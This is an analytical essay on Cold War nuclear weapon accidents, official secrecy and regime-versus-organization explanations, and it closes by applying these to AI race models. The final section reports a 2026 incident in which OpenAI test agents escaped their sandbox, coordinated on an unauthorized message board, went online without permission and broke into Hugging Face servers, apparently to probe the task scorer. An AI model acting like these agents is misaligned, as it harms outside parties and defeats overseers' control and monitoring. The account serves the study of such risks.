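Much of the American record is still secret. Censors blacked out parts of the 1967 list under the atomic secrecy law. The National Security Archive requested Stevens's history of weapon safety in March 2014 and published it in November 2022, with much of the section on Goldsboro missing. Stevens cites over 200 reports, many of them still classified. The released text does describe a hazard that no accident list would include, because it never caused an accident. Los Alamos called it "POPCORN", and it meant that one exploding weapon might set off others stored or carried beside it. A 1975 letter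 to the Atomic Energy Commission still said "there may be a problem".

### Pages removed from a published history

The government can also withdraw records after publishing them. In 2021 the State Department published a volume of its official history with a 15-page appendix on Able Archer, a NATO exercise held in November 1983. According to The Daily Beast's *State Department Deletes Records About Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*, the volume disappeared from the department's website in 2022 and returned in January 2025 without those pages. The Washington Post reported the removal in November 2025.

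The most important document was a 1989 memo by Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who was retiring as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. He wrote that a Soviet air army had gone on alert during the exercise, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The appendix also contained a reply in which the CIA called some of his concerns legitimate.

The National Security Archive had sued to obtain the original memo, and in 2024 an appeals court upheld the CIA's refusal to release it. The State Department cited this ruling as its reason for the removal, but the court had not addressed withdrawing text that was already public. An official told the Post that the department did not have to announce the change. The Archive called the removal the first known case of its kind and put copies of the pages online, so the information is still public, but the official history no longer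 includes what Perroots wrote.

American secrecy also limits what historians know about the Soviet Union. Perroots's evidence about the Soviet air army came from intercepted signals, and outsiders have no Soviet file to use instead.

### An explosion reported as an air crash

On 24 October 1960 a prototype of the R-16, a new Soviet long-range missile, exploded on its launch pad at Baikonur in Kazakhstan. It killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Strategic Rocket Forces, and dozens of other people. The published accounts do not mention a nuclear warhead, so this was probably not a nuclear weapon accident. But they show in unusual detail how Soviet officials concealed a disaster.

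RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reconstructs the events from documents and eyewitness accounts. Nedelin and the designer, Mikhail Yangel, wanted a successful launch before the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution on 7 November. On 23 October the crew fuelled the missile, which began to leak. A faulty control panel then broke the wrong seals, after which the missile could stay fuelled for only two days. The crew had no procedure for draining it. The head of the test range later said that his team had proposed doing so anyway but was refused.

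The head of the test range ordered a chair for Nedelin, who sat 15 to 20 metres from the missile while people worked on it. They were doing several tests at once to save time. They had already switched on the missile's batteries when someone noticed that a device controlling the launch sequence was in the wrong position. Resetting it started the second-stage engine, which burned through the first stage's fuel tank with about 250 people nearby.

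The Kremlin learned the truth that night from a message saying that casualties could number 100 or more. Leonid Brezhnev arrived the next morning with a commission, which blamed overconfident managers and a design fault in the control system. It recommended more tests and safer procedures. Officials told the public only that Nedelin had died in an air crash, and advised relatives of the other victims to give the same explanation. At first, officials wouldn't even tell the local hospital which chemical had poisoned the survivors.

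The official Soviet media first reported the explosion in April 1989, in the magazine Ogonyok, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster*. The Yeltsin government later released the casualty list from the Communist Party's files. It names 74 people killed at the pad. Another 16 died of their injuries, and searchers found two more bodies, for a total of 92. Other estimates range from 60 to 150. The documents did not settle the dispute over Nedelin's presence at the pad. His associates describe it as dedication, while other veterans say he distracted the crew and made the work more dangerous.

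Foreigners had known part of the story for decades. An Italian news agency reported in December 1960 that a rocket explosion had killed 100 people. The Space Review's *A mystery, wrapped in an enigma, surrounding an explosion* describes a top-secret 1965 CIA report that combined evidence of a failed launch attempt, a possible explosion near the Aral Sea and unusually heavy air traffic between Baikonur and a missile factory. The CIA correctly suspected that the rocket was an R-16. It did not publish its findings, and some Western experts still thought that a Mars rocket had exploded, according to The Space Review's *Unleashing hell*.

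### What else survives on the Soviet side

Baikonur is better documented than most Soviet cases because the party file became public and many people survived. For B-59, historians depend on veterans' memories, which are much harder to check.

Foreign observers could most easily detect Soviet accidents at sea, where Soviet submarines operated near American ships and aircraft. American patrol aircraft photographed K-219 as it burned on the surface. An accident in a warhead depot deep inside the country might have left nothing for foreigners to see. The known Soviet cases therefore probably overrepresent submarine accidents relative to accidents in storage or transport.

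The Soviet archives opened only partly in the early 1990s, and access has since become harder. The most useful military files, those on warheads and warning systems, have stayed largely closed. Schlosser suggests using the Soviet Union's high rate of industrial accidents as a guide to how it handled nuclear weapons. This is a reasonable first guess but a weak one, because a government may take much more care with its nuclear weapons than with its factories.

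### Why the totals mislead

Suppose that each country had 40 accidents. If the United States disclosed 80% of them and the Soviet Union 10%, the public record would show

40 × 0.80 = 32 American accidents and 40 × 0.10 = 4 Soviet accidents.

If the two countries had the same number of accidents but the United States disclosed eight times as large a share of them, it would look eight times as accident-prone. Correcting the totals would require knowing both disclosure rates, and nobody knows the Soviet rate. Four known Soviet accidents would suggest a true total of 80 if the rate was 5%, and 8 if it was 50%.

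Chance adds more uncertainty. If each of 40 accidents independently had a 10% chance of becoming public, historians would usually find between one and eight of them.

Disclosure also depends on how serious an accident is. Suppose that each country had 10 severe accidents and 30 minor ones, and that the United States disclosed 80% of each kind, while the Soviet Union disclosed only three severe accidents that it could not hide and one minor one.

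| | Severe accidents known | Minor accidents known | Share that are severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 | 24 | 25% |
| Soviet Union | 3 | 1 | 75% |

Soviet accidents now look both rarer and worse than American ones, although the two countries' real records are identical.

Correcting for secrecy alone could put the Soviet total too high. The Soviet Union may actually have had fewer nuclear weapons accidents, because it did not fly armed bombers around the clock and it stored many of its warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft for longer than the United States did. The Pentagon says most aircraft accidents on its list happened on airborne alert or while crews were moving aircraft or weapons between bases.

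A lower Soviet accident count would not prove that Soviet crews were more careful. Suppose that American crews made 30,000 flights with nuclear weapons and had one accident per 1,000 flights, while Soviet crews made 2,000 flights and had two per 1,000. The United States would have 30 accidents and the Soviet Union 4, although each Soviet flight was twice as likely to end in an accident. A fair comparison would need the number of flights, road journeys and loading operations on both sides, but the Soviet figures are not public.

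Rumours can also exaggerate Soviet accidents. The CIA heard that up to 300 people had died at Baikonur, more than three times the toll that later documents support.

The political scientist Andrew Bennett argues that a better list of nuclear close calls could at least provide a lower bound on the danger, since the true number is presumably higher than the public one. A lower bound is useful for judging the overall risk, but it doesn't help much in comparing the two countries, because a minimum for each does not show which had more close calls.

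### What a clean record proves

No accident on the Pentagon's list produced even a partial nuclear explosion. If each accident had the same chance *p* of producing one, and the accidents were independent, the chance of 32 accidents without an explosion would be (1 − *p*)³². Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest value of *p* that the record leaves reasonably open:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/32) ≈ 0.089, or about 9%.

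As with the 23 weapons that had been in fires, very different risks fit the record.

| True risk per accident | Chance of no nuclear explosion in 32 accidents |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 72% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 9% | 5% |

If only 16 of the accidents could have caused a nuclear explosion, as Schlosser says, the upper limit on the chance of one per accident rises to about 17%. Using all 1,000 or so events on the secret list would lower it to about 0.3%, but this would be misleading because the list includes events such as a dummy bomb on a tennis court, which are no evidence of whether a live bomb would explode.

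For the Soviet Union, four known accidents without a nuclear explosion would give an upper limit of 53%, which is too high to be of almost any use. If there were really 40 Soviet accidents and none produced a large nuclear explosion, the limit would drop to about 7%. Other countries would probably have detected a large nuclear explosion even if they had never heard of the accident that caused it, so outsiders can be more confident that the Soviet Union had no large accidental nuclear explosion than about how many accidents it had.

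These limits describe the average accident in the past. Schlosser thinks modern weapons are much safer but argues that an accidental detonation will happen eventually as long as the risk is above zero. This is true if the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level above zero. But if people kept reducing the risk, so that it started at 1 in 1,000 and halved every ten years, the chance of a detonation over all future time would be about 1.5%.

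### Luck or working safeguards

The same problem arises with false alarms and crises, where the feared outcome is war. In the Chatham House study *Too Close for Comfort*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) examined 13 cases of near nuclear use from 1962 to 2002, but not weapon accidents like Goldsboro. They concluded that the world had been lucky and that individuals had several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying procedures. They considered the risk high even if the probability was low, because the consequences would be so severe. They also warned that the absence of known incidents in China and North Korea does not mean there were none. The same caution applies to the Soviet Union.

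Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the study, developed the argument further in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), where he urged scholars of international security to take luck seriously. He argued that people learn too little from past crises and become overconfident about controlling the next one. On this view, calling an escape a success is dangerous because it removes the reason to fix whatever went wrong.

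Tertrais (2017) reached the opposite conclusion in *“On the brink”—really?*, after reviewing 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had been careful, and that none of these events had come very close to nuclear war. If dozens of people in several countries all acted prudently, it is hard to attribute every good outcome to luck.

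His evidence supports the claim that prudence was common, but it does not show that prudence was enough. Suppose that people and equipment prevented disaster 98% of the time. The chance of getting through 49 independent events would be

0.98⁴⁹ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

A disaster would then have been more likely than not, even though nearly everyone acted well. If the success rate was 99.9%, the chance of getting through all 49 events without a disaster would be 95%. Both rates are consistent with what happened. The figures assume that all 49 events were equally dangerous, which they were not.

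Lewis and colleagues treat a person's decision to depart from procedure as a lucky escape, but an organization may train people and put them in the chain of command partly so that they can use their judgment. If every good outcome counts as luck, no evidence could show that a safeguard worked.

One way to separate safeguards from luck is to ask whether whatever stopped each event was there by design and would probably be there again. In November 1979, officers identified NORAD's warning as false using sensors that they had every night, so it was mainly a safeguard that stopped that event. Petrov was on duty in 1983 only by chance, so luck played a larger part. The drive that stopped the fighters at Volk Field in 1962 was improvised.

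Goldsboro is harder to classify. Engineers had put the arm/safe switch in the bomb to prevent an accidental detonation, and it did. But Schlosser says that other switches of the same design later proved defective, so the United States was also lucky that this one worked.

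## Regime type or organization: comparing the cases

American and Soviet accidents started in much the same ways, but the two governments often handled them differently afterwards. Organizational factors better explain how the accidents started, while regime type better explains how long they stayed secret and who could demand changes.

| Case | Immediate cause | Readiness pressure | Failed safeguard | Last barrier | Who was blamed | Time to disclosure | Lasting change |
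|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, 1961 | Bomber broke up after a fuel leak | Airborne alert | Safing pins | Arm/safe switch | Nobody, as far as is known | Crash at once; official memo on the switch after 52 years | New switches in the bombs |
| B-59, 1962 | Crew took signals for an attack | Nuclear torpedo carried into a crisis | Contact with Moscow | Officers aboard | Captains, for surfacing | 33 years | None clearly due to it |
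| NORAD, 1979–80 | Test data on live screens; faulty circuit | Minutes to respond | Separation of tests from real warnings | Officers checking other sensors | A technician, then a chip | Days | Separate test computer, new checks |
| Damascus, 1980 | Dropped socket | Missile kept fuelled | Rules on tools | The warhead's own design | Airmen at the silo | At once, except for the warhead | Sirens; Titans retired by 1987 |
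| Oko, 1983 | Sunlight on clouds | Satellites rushed into service | Software checks | Petrov, then the officers above him | Petrov, over paperwork | About 10 years | New software |
| K-219, 1986 | Seawater in a missile tube | More patrols than the yards could support | Seal on the tube | Crew, who shut down the reactors | Captain and two officers | 1 day | None known |

### Similar accidents on both sides

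Two lesser-known Soviet accidents closely resemble American ones. In January 1978 a senior party official visited an early-warning radar in the Soviet Far East. According to Podvig, the unit's commander demonstrated the system by running its combat computer in training mode, without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to all the higher command centres, including that of the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. Less than two years later, test data reached NORAD's live screens. The Soviet commander was showing off for a party official, while NORAD had been refused money for a separate test computer, but both systems allowed practice data to pass for a real attack.

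In September 1977, a Soviet crew was loading a nuclear-armed missile into a submarine at Vilyuchinsk, in Kamchatka, when a mistake damaged the missile's fuel tanks. The missile caught fire and exploded, throwing the warhead into the water undamaged. At Damascus three years later, a mistake during routine work punctured a fuel tank, and the explosion also threw the warhead clear.

Both countries were also overconfident. The American Joint Chiefs called the risk of an accidental detonation negligible, and Soviet designers wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Nobody could have tested a system well enough to confirm odds that low. Officers in both countries hid information from their own leaders. Someone at Malmstrom altered evidence, and the Soviet submarine commanders left B-59's torpedo out of their report.

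In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent the command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Only one of about 30 centres did so. Officers at the others correctly recognized the order as a mistake and ignored it. This suggests that fear of superiors was not the main Soviet problem, because fearful officers would probably have obeyed a doubtful order. However, officers might also have ignored a genuine order in a real emergency.

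These similarities are the best evidence for the organizational explanation. Defenders of the regime explanation can reasonably reply that what happens after an accident can still differ even when the causes are similar.

### Where the regimes differed

People outside the American military could raise safety concerns in ways that had no Soviet equivalent. Bob Peurifoy could brief a visiting senator about an unsafe warhead, and the laboratory directors could contradict the Air Force at a Senate hearing. The officers of K-219 had nobody outside the navy and the party to tell that a third of them were new. Americans also learned of the accidents at Goldsboro and Damascus and of NORAD's alarms within days, while the Soviet public waited a decade or more to hear about B-59 and the satellite alarm.

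However, the public learned much less about how close these accidents had come to disaster. It waited longer for official confirmation that a single switch had stopped the Goldsboro bomb from detonating than it did for the story of B-59. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* suggests a reason. A government that relies on nuclear threats is tempted to keep secrets, because openness may reveal weakness, and to concentrate power in one leader, because this makes retaliation more believable. A democracy may therefore run its nuclear forces in a rather undemocratic way. If so, the American and Soviet governments ran their arsenals more similarly than they ran their countries, which would weaken any effect of regime type.

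The apparent Soviet advantage in warhead custody began for a practical reason, according to Podvig. The first Soviet weapons were stored as components that only specialized crews could assemble, so the nuclear industry kept them during the first decade. Political distrust, which looks like the origin of this arrangement, may explain why Soviet leaders kept strict control after the technical reason had gone.

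### Rivalry as a third explanation

Both countries kept weapons ready because they feared each other. American bombers flew armed because SAC expected a surprise attack, and Soviet submarines made more patrols in response to new American missiles in Europe. Bruce Blair thought the always/never problem would arise in any nuclear rivalry, according to *A Limit to Safety* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). On this view, generals under any government would have faced the same pressure.

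The two superpowers alone cannot show how much of the danger came from their rivalry. Suppose that the danger in each country is the sum of three parts: *o* from the habits of large military organizations, *v* from the rivalry, and a part that depends on the regime, *d* for the American democracy and *s* for the Soviet system. Then

United States: *o* + *v* + *d*

Soviet Union: *o* + *v* + *s*

Subtracting the American total from the Soviet total leaves *s* − *d*, the effect of the regime, provided that nothing else differed. But *o* and *v* appear together in both totals, so more cases from the same two countries cannot separate them. A nuclear-armed democracy with no rival would have a danger of *o* + *d*, and subtracting that from the American total would leave *v*. The parts also affect each other. A rivalry can make officers more secretive, for instance, so a simple sum would miss part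 of the rivalry's effect.

No nuclear state has been entirely free of enemies. Britain and France are imperfect comparison cases because both feared the Soviet Union, although neither tried to match its arsenal. If their forces kept fewer weapons ready but still had the same falsified reports and hidden weaknesses in their backups, that would support the organizational explanation. If they had far fewer accidents per weapon handled, rivalry would look more important.

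France also shows that a nuclear danger can arise without pressure from a rival, in this case from disobedient officers in a democracy. In April 1961, French generals attempted a coup in Algiers while the government had a nuclear device at its test site in the Algerian desert. Bruno Tertrais examines the episode in a chapter of *Nuclear Weapons*, a collection on securing arsenals during political turmoil.

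Such comparisons are still uncommon. Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, found that scholars had done far less to explain how states run their nuclear forces than why they acquire them. He still had to start largely from the frameworks that Peter Feaver and Scott Sagan developed soon after the Cold War.

### Accidents followed the weapons that were kept ready

The Soviet armed forces kept some nuclear weapons at much higher readiness than others, which allows a comparison within one country. According to Podvig, Soviet bombers apparently took off with nuclear weapons only for tests. He knows of one landing with a live weapon aboard, after an aborted test. Submarines carried nuclear weapons on continuous patrols, and three sank with nuclear weapons aboard. He reports two explosions of land-based missiles in silos, both in 1967, when the Soviet Union had recently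 begun to keep warheads on its silo-based missiles.

Regime type cannot explain this pattern, because the same party ruled all these forces. Secrecy might explain some of it, since foreigners could observe submarines more easily. But the bombers' clean record is at least plausible, because aircraft that do not carry nuclear weapons cannot crash with them. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet accidents are known, which seems reasonable for lost submarines but less so for storage sites.

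American experience supports the same conclusion. No American accident scattered plutonium between the end of airborne alert in 1968 and the Drell panel's report in 1990, even though the rivalry and elections continued and SAC still controlled the bombers. Warheads also became safer during those years, but taking armed bombers out of the air ended the flights on which the worst accidents had happened.

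Keeping weapons ready therefore made accidents more likely, but the rivalry did not require both countries to keep the same weapons ready. Soviet planners expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis, which would give them time to prepare. In the late 1960s they considered launch on warning and rejected it in favour of retaliating after an attack. American planners worried more about a surprise attack.

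Technology and geography explain part of the difference in readiness, so the Soviet choice was not simply wiser. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos, so Moscow could wait before launching. Soviet radars also gave Moscow too little time to launch on warning safely. But governments also had some freedom to decide how many weapons to keep ready.

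### Changes within each country

Comparing one country at two dates avoids many of these problems, because much of its military organization and geography stays the same. Soviet officials concealed the 1960 Baikonur explosion for over 28 years, but announced the 1986 fire on K-219 in about a day. The Communist Party still ruled alone in 1986, without a free press or competitive elections, so faster disclosure did not require a change of regime. Soviet leaders had learned from Chernobyl that silence could embarrass them.

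The change had limits. Moscow acknowledged the K-219 accident, which foreigners could see, but in the same year said nothing about the 1983 satellite alarm, which they could not see. The first official report on Baikonur fits the regime explanation better, because it came a month after the country's first contested national elections in decades. None of this shows that Soviet weapons became safer. Podvig says it is not known whether the institutions that handled them learned from their accidents, and he thinks secrecy and strict separation between units made learning harder.

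Some evidence suggests that the Soviet military could learn without outsiders. After the silo explosions of 1967, crews followed procedures that limited the chances of damaging an armed missile, and installed the warhead only after the missile was in its silo and fuelled. According to an official account, no similar explosion followed, although outsiders could not check this. Programmers also corrected Oko's software after the 1983 alarm.

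American insiders also corrected some faults, such as the unsafe artillery shells found in 1988. Insiders in both countries seem to have found it difficult to give up readiness. Sandia had warned about the SRAM-A missile, but Defense Secretary Cheney took it off alert only after a Senate hearing and a newspaper report. There is no sign that the Soviet navy cut its patrols because K-219 sank, and nobody outside the government could have required it to.

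The best evidence that external review made American weapons safer has a weakness. Exposure probably worked for the SRAM-A and airborne alert partly because readiness had already become less valuable. And the Minuteman launch codes improved in 1977 without exposure, because SAC wanted fewer crews.

Public pressure can also do harm. After Chernobyl, democracies took longer to build new nuclear power plants and so kept older, less safe ones running. Outside review is more useful when the reviewers understand the alternatives, as the Drell panel did.

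### Khrushchev and the leaders who followed

If personal rule was the problem, Soviet command should have become more careful after Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, and in some ways it did. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders paid little attention to nuclear command during the early deployments. In the later 1960s, a high-level commission studied nuclear strategy to settle a dispute between missile designers. Engineers then considered questions such as how many people should take part in a launch decision.

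The Soviet Union, a one-party state, had a more collective procedure for ordering a nuclear launch than the democratic United States did. The American president needed nobody's agreement, while the Soviet general secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone. Podvig believes that a conference call about a suspected attack had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.

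The rushed launch at Baikonur and the decision to send missiles to Cuba also came under Khrushchev, but they are hard to blame on him alone. Marshal Nedelin and the missile's designer wanted the launch before an anniversary, and political deadlines existed before Khrushchev. He was also not an unchecked personal ruler, since his colleagues could remove him. His successors inherited faster missiles, which made careful planning more necessary, and better communications, which made central control easier.

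Collective leadership did not prevent the 1978 training alarm or the loss of K-219. It may have improved the most important decisions, such as when to retaliate, without changing how ordinary units behaved. Khrushchev's time in power is therefore weak evidence about the effects of personal rule. The Soviet Union was most clearly a personal dictatorship under Stalin, but it had too few nuclear weapons then for a useful comparison.

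### Hanford and Mayak

The plants that made plutonium for the two arsenals, Hanford in Washington State and Mayak in the southern Urals, were outside the armed forces but had many of the same problems. According to History News Network, each country built a city for its plant, Richland for Hanford and Ozersk for Mayak. The historian Kate Brown compares the two cities in her book *Plutopia*.

A review in Physics World reports that supervisors at the Soviet plant at Mayak and the American plant at Hanford demanded loyalty and secrecy, assured the public that all was safe, and intimidated whistle-blowers. The Soviet supervisors worked for state agencies, and the American ones for companies such as General Electric. In 1957 a storage container at Mayak overheated and exploded, contaminating part of the Urals on the scale of Chernobyl. The authorities ordered villages along the polluted Techa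 river to move, but this took years and some people never left. Near Hanford, land speculators had areas irrigated and sold to farmers, and nobody told the farmers about the risks.

The total releases are uncertain. Carnegie Council's *Plutopia* (2017), an interview with Kate Brown, puts each plant's release at almost four times that of Chernobyl, while Physics World's *Plutonium's toxic legacy* gives "two Chernobyls' worth". The managers' similar behavior is better evidence than either figure.

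American elections and newspapers did not warn the farmers near Hanford, which is a serious problem for a simple version of the regime explanation. But Hanford was a secret weapons plant in a town that depended on it. According to the Wilson Center, most residents of that town and of Ozersk, its Soviet counterpart, were content to give up some rights for material security. People in Ozersk voted to keep their fences and guards after the Soviet Union collapsed. The people who knew most about the plants therefore had good reasons not to complain. The regime explanation works only if people can see a danger and want to act on it.

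The plants do not isolate the effect of rivalry either, because both existed to supply the arms race.

### Civilian control in newer nuclear states

India and Pakistan were rivals but controlled their armed forces very differently, so comparing them is another test of the regime explanation. Sagan (2001), in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, writes that India's civilian leaders largely kept soldiers out of nuclear decisions. In Pakistan, the civilian prime minister Benazir Bhutto said the army had not consulted her before ordering the country's first nuclear weapon to be assembled in 1990.

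Civilian leaders stopped some dangerous plans. In 1954 President Eisenhower rejected the Air Force chief of staff's advice to attack the Soviet Union before it had a larger arsenal. In the early 1980s Indira Gandhi's government rejected a plan to attack Pakistan's nuclear facility at Kahuta.

But civilian control in India did not prevent the Brasstacks crisis of 1986–87. The Indian army held an exercise near Pakistan with about 250,000 troops and 1,500 tanks, and both countries moved forces towards the border. Sagan argues that India's army chief, General Sundarji, hoped to provoke Pakistan and then destroy its nuclear programme, though many scholars thought that Pakistan had misread a routine exercise. A senior Indian commander wrote in his memoirs that Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi did not know of the plan. Sagan's case depends heavily on what Sundarji's fellow officers later said, so the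 general's motive remains disputed. If Sagan is right, the prime minister was poorly informed about his army's aims despite civilian control.

Sagan still wants more civilian control, but he warns in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that American efforts to encourage it would probably work best where they were least needed, because armies that already hold political power are unlikely to give it up.

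### Statistics on regimes and industrial accidents

Nuclear weapon accidents are too rare and too secret for a useful statistical comparison of regimes, but industrial accidents are common enough to study. Even so, *Can we prevent disasters* found only a few studies of what makes a disaster more likely in a country, and their results were mixed. One study, from 1982, pointed to the effectiveness and stability of the government, its resources and social conditions, but did not separate natural disasters from technological ones.

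*Do sanctions spell disaster?* (2020) tests the role of regime type more directly by studying how economic sanctions affect safety. Sanctions should reduce the chances of an accident by lowering factory output, but they also cut companies' income, which may lead them to spend less on safety. Governments can prevent this by enforcing safety rules, and elected governments have more reason to because voters can remove them. The study found that sanctions increased accident damage only in non-democracies.

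This supports the regime explanation. Constant underreporting in dictatorships would not produce the result, because it would not make damage rise when sanctions were imposed. But the argument depends on a government enforcing rules on someone else. The government owned the nuclear weapons, wrote the rules for them, and could classify the evidence.

Chinese figures show how hard it is to use official accident data. In 2004 each province received "death ceilings" for different kinds of accident, and officials who exceeded them risked their promotions. Fisman and Wang (2017) studied this programme in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*. An official can stay below a ceiling by preventing deaths or by reporting fewer of them. Chinese mines have also left subcontracted workers out of their figures and described accidents as natural disasters. A Soviet officer who reported only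 good news would have been responding to a similar temptation.

Differences within a regime can also matter. Jia and Nie (2017), in *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, argue that Chinese regulators and mining firms are more likely to collude when power is decentralized. Yamamura (2011), in *Public sector corruption and the probability of technological disasters*, studies corruption across countries. He accounts for democracy by giving each country its own baseline, which removes any lasting difference between countries, so his results offer little evidence on whether democracies are safer.

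Civil nuclear power would make a closer comparison with nuclear weapons than mining would. But *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear power plant accidents, left the effects of state ownership and different kinds of regulation to future research.

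## What the comparison implies for AI developers in competition

Competition gives companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) a reason to accept some danger, because precautions take time and a rival may get ahead. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar reason to keep missiles ready to fire. In July 2026, AI systems under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into another company's computers. The published reports are detailed enough to compare this incident with the Cold War cases.

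### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which it cannot change, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

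A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. A team does not care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. Teams' capabilities range from 0 to μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

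Suppose that two teams know nothing about either team's capability and have both chosen the same *s*. One of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* × *e* / μ = 1/2, so *s* = μ / (2*e*).

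With μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, two teams both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity drops to 0.5, both choose complete safety, and the chance is zero. Five teams with an enmity of 1 would choose a safety level of 0.2, which makes a disaster 80% likely.

Racing like this leaves both hostile teams worse off. Each can expect 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, whereas each could expect 0.5 if both were completely safe. But either team could then do better by cutting its precautions slightly, so neither can rely on the other to stay completely safe.

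The result also depends on what the teams know. For two teams with μ = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak is tempted to take risks to compensate, and a leading team is also tempted to take risks when it knows a rival is close behind.

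This is an argument only for secrecy about capabilities. Every team in the modeled race knows exactly how dangerous its own choices are, whereas the people at Goldsboro and on K-219 did not, and secrecy made it harder for them to find out. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder the trust that teams need to reach an agreement.

### Later versions of the race

In the original race, the teams compete once, each makes a single choice, and nobody can catch a careless team before the end. *To regulate or not* (2019) spreads the race over many rounds. Careful teams pay for their precautions and move more slowly, while careless teams may suffer a setback and lose their gains.

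 *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers find out about a team's carelessness and refuse its product.

Suppose a careless team works twice as fast as a careful rival and so earns two-thirds of the income in each round instead of half. If customers find out one time in four, and the team earns nothing in those rounds, its average share is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, no more than it would earn by being careful. This calculation leaves out the cost of precautions and the prize for finishing first, both of which make carelessness more attractive. Even so, outside scrutiny can slow a race without making anyone more cautious by nature.

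*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. If a catastrophe would hurt everyone no matter who caused it, it does not affect how each side compares moving first with moving second. Even a much worse catastrophe would therefore not slow the race, because each side would still fear coming second.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the idea that each side does best by racing no matter what the other does. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The paper argues that racing raises the risk to the racer, makes opponents more likely to race too, and may bring smaller benefits than supporters of racing expect. The two papers disagree mainly about how bad it would be to come second and whether a rival would respond to restraint, and neither question can be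 settled with algebra.

Newer work also complicates the finding that ignorance is safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a study by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The two results are compatible because rivals with no agreement may use information about each other to decide when to take risks, while rivals who have agreed to slow down need that information to check that the other is slowing down.

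*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people behaved much as the theory of racing suggests, though not because of the size of the risk. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice was faster and paid more at once, but it built up a risk to the person who made it, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The data did not support the planned comparison between these groups. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind explained people's choices, but attitudes to risk did not. The participants endangered only their own payoffs, so the experiment is weak evidence about people whose mistakes could hurt everyone.

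### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It used agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents left the isolated environment they were supposed to work in and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack.

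| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service |
| Late May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to the tests but advise that they need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff take the damaged service offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
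| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

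Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, also examined the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

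The two reports differ on the purpose of the attack. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had the right answers but wrongly assumed, in their written reasoning, that the scorer would check how they had got them. According to OpenAI, the attack did not improve their scores.

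### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. The team that saw the unauthorized messages in May did not make the messages' importance clear to the leaders who handled the July outage. This resembles the Cold War cases in which one part of an organization knew about a danger and another part made the decision. Nothing published suggests that OpenAI's staff feared punishment, as Soviet officers often did, so poor communication between the two groups is a better explanation than fear.

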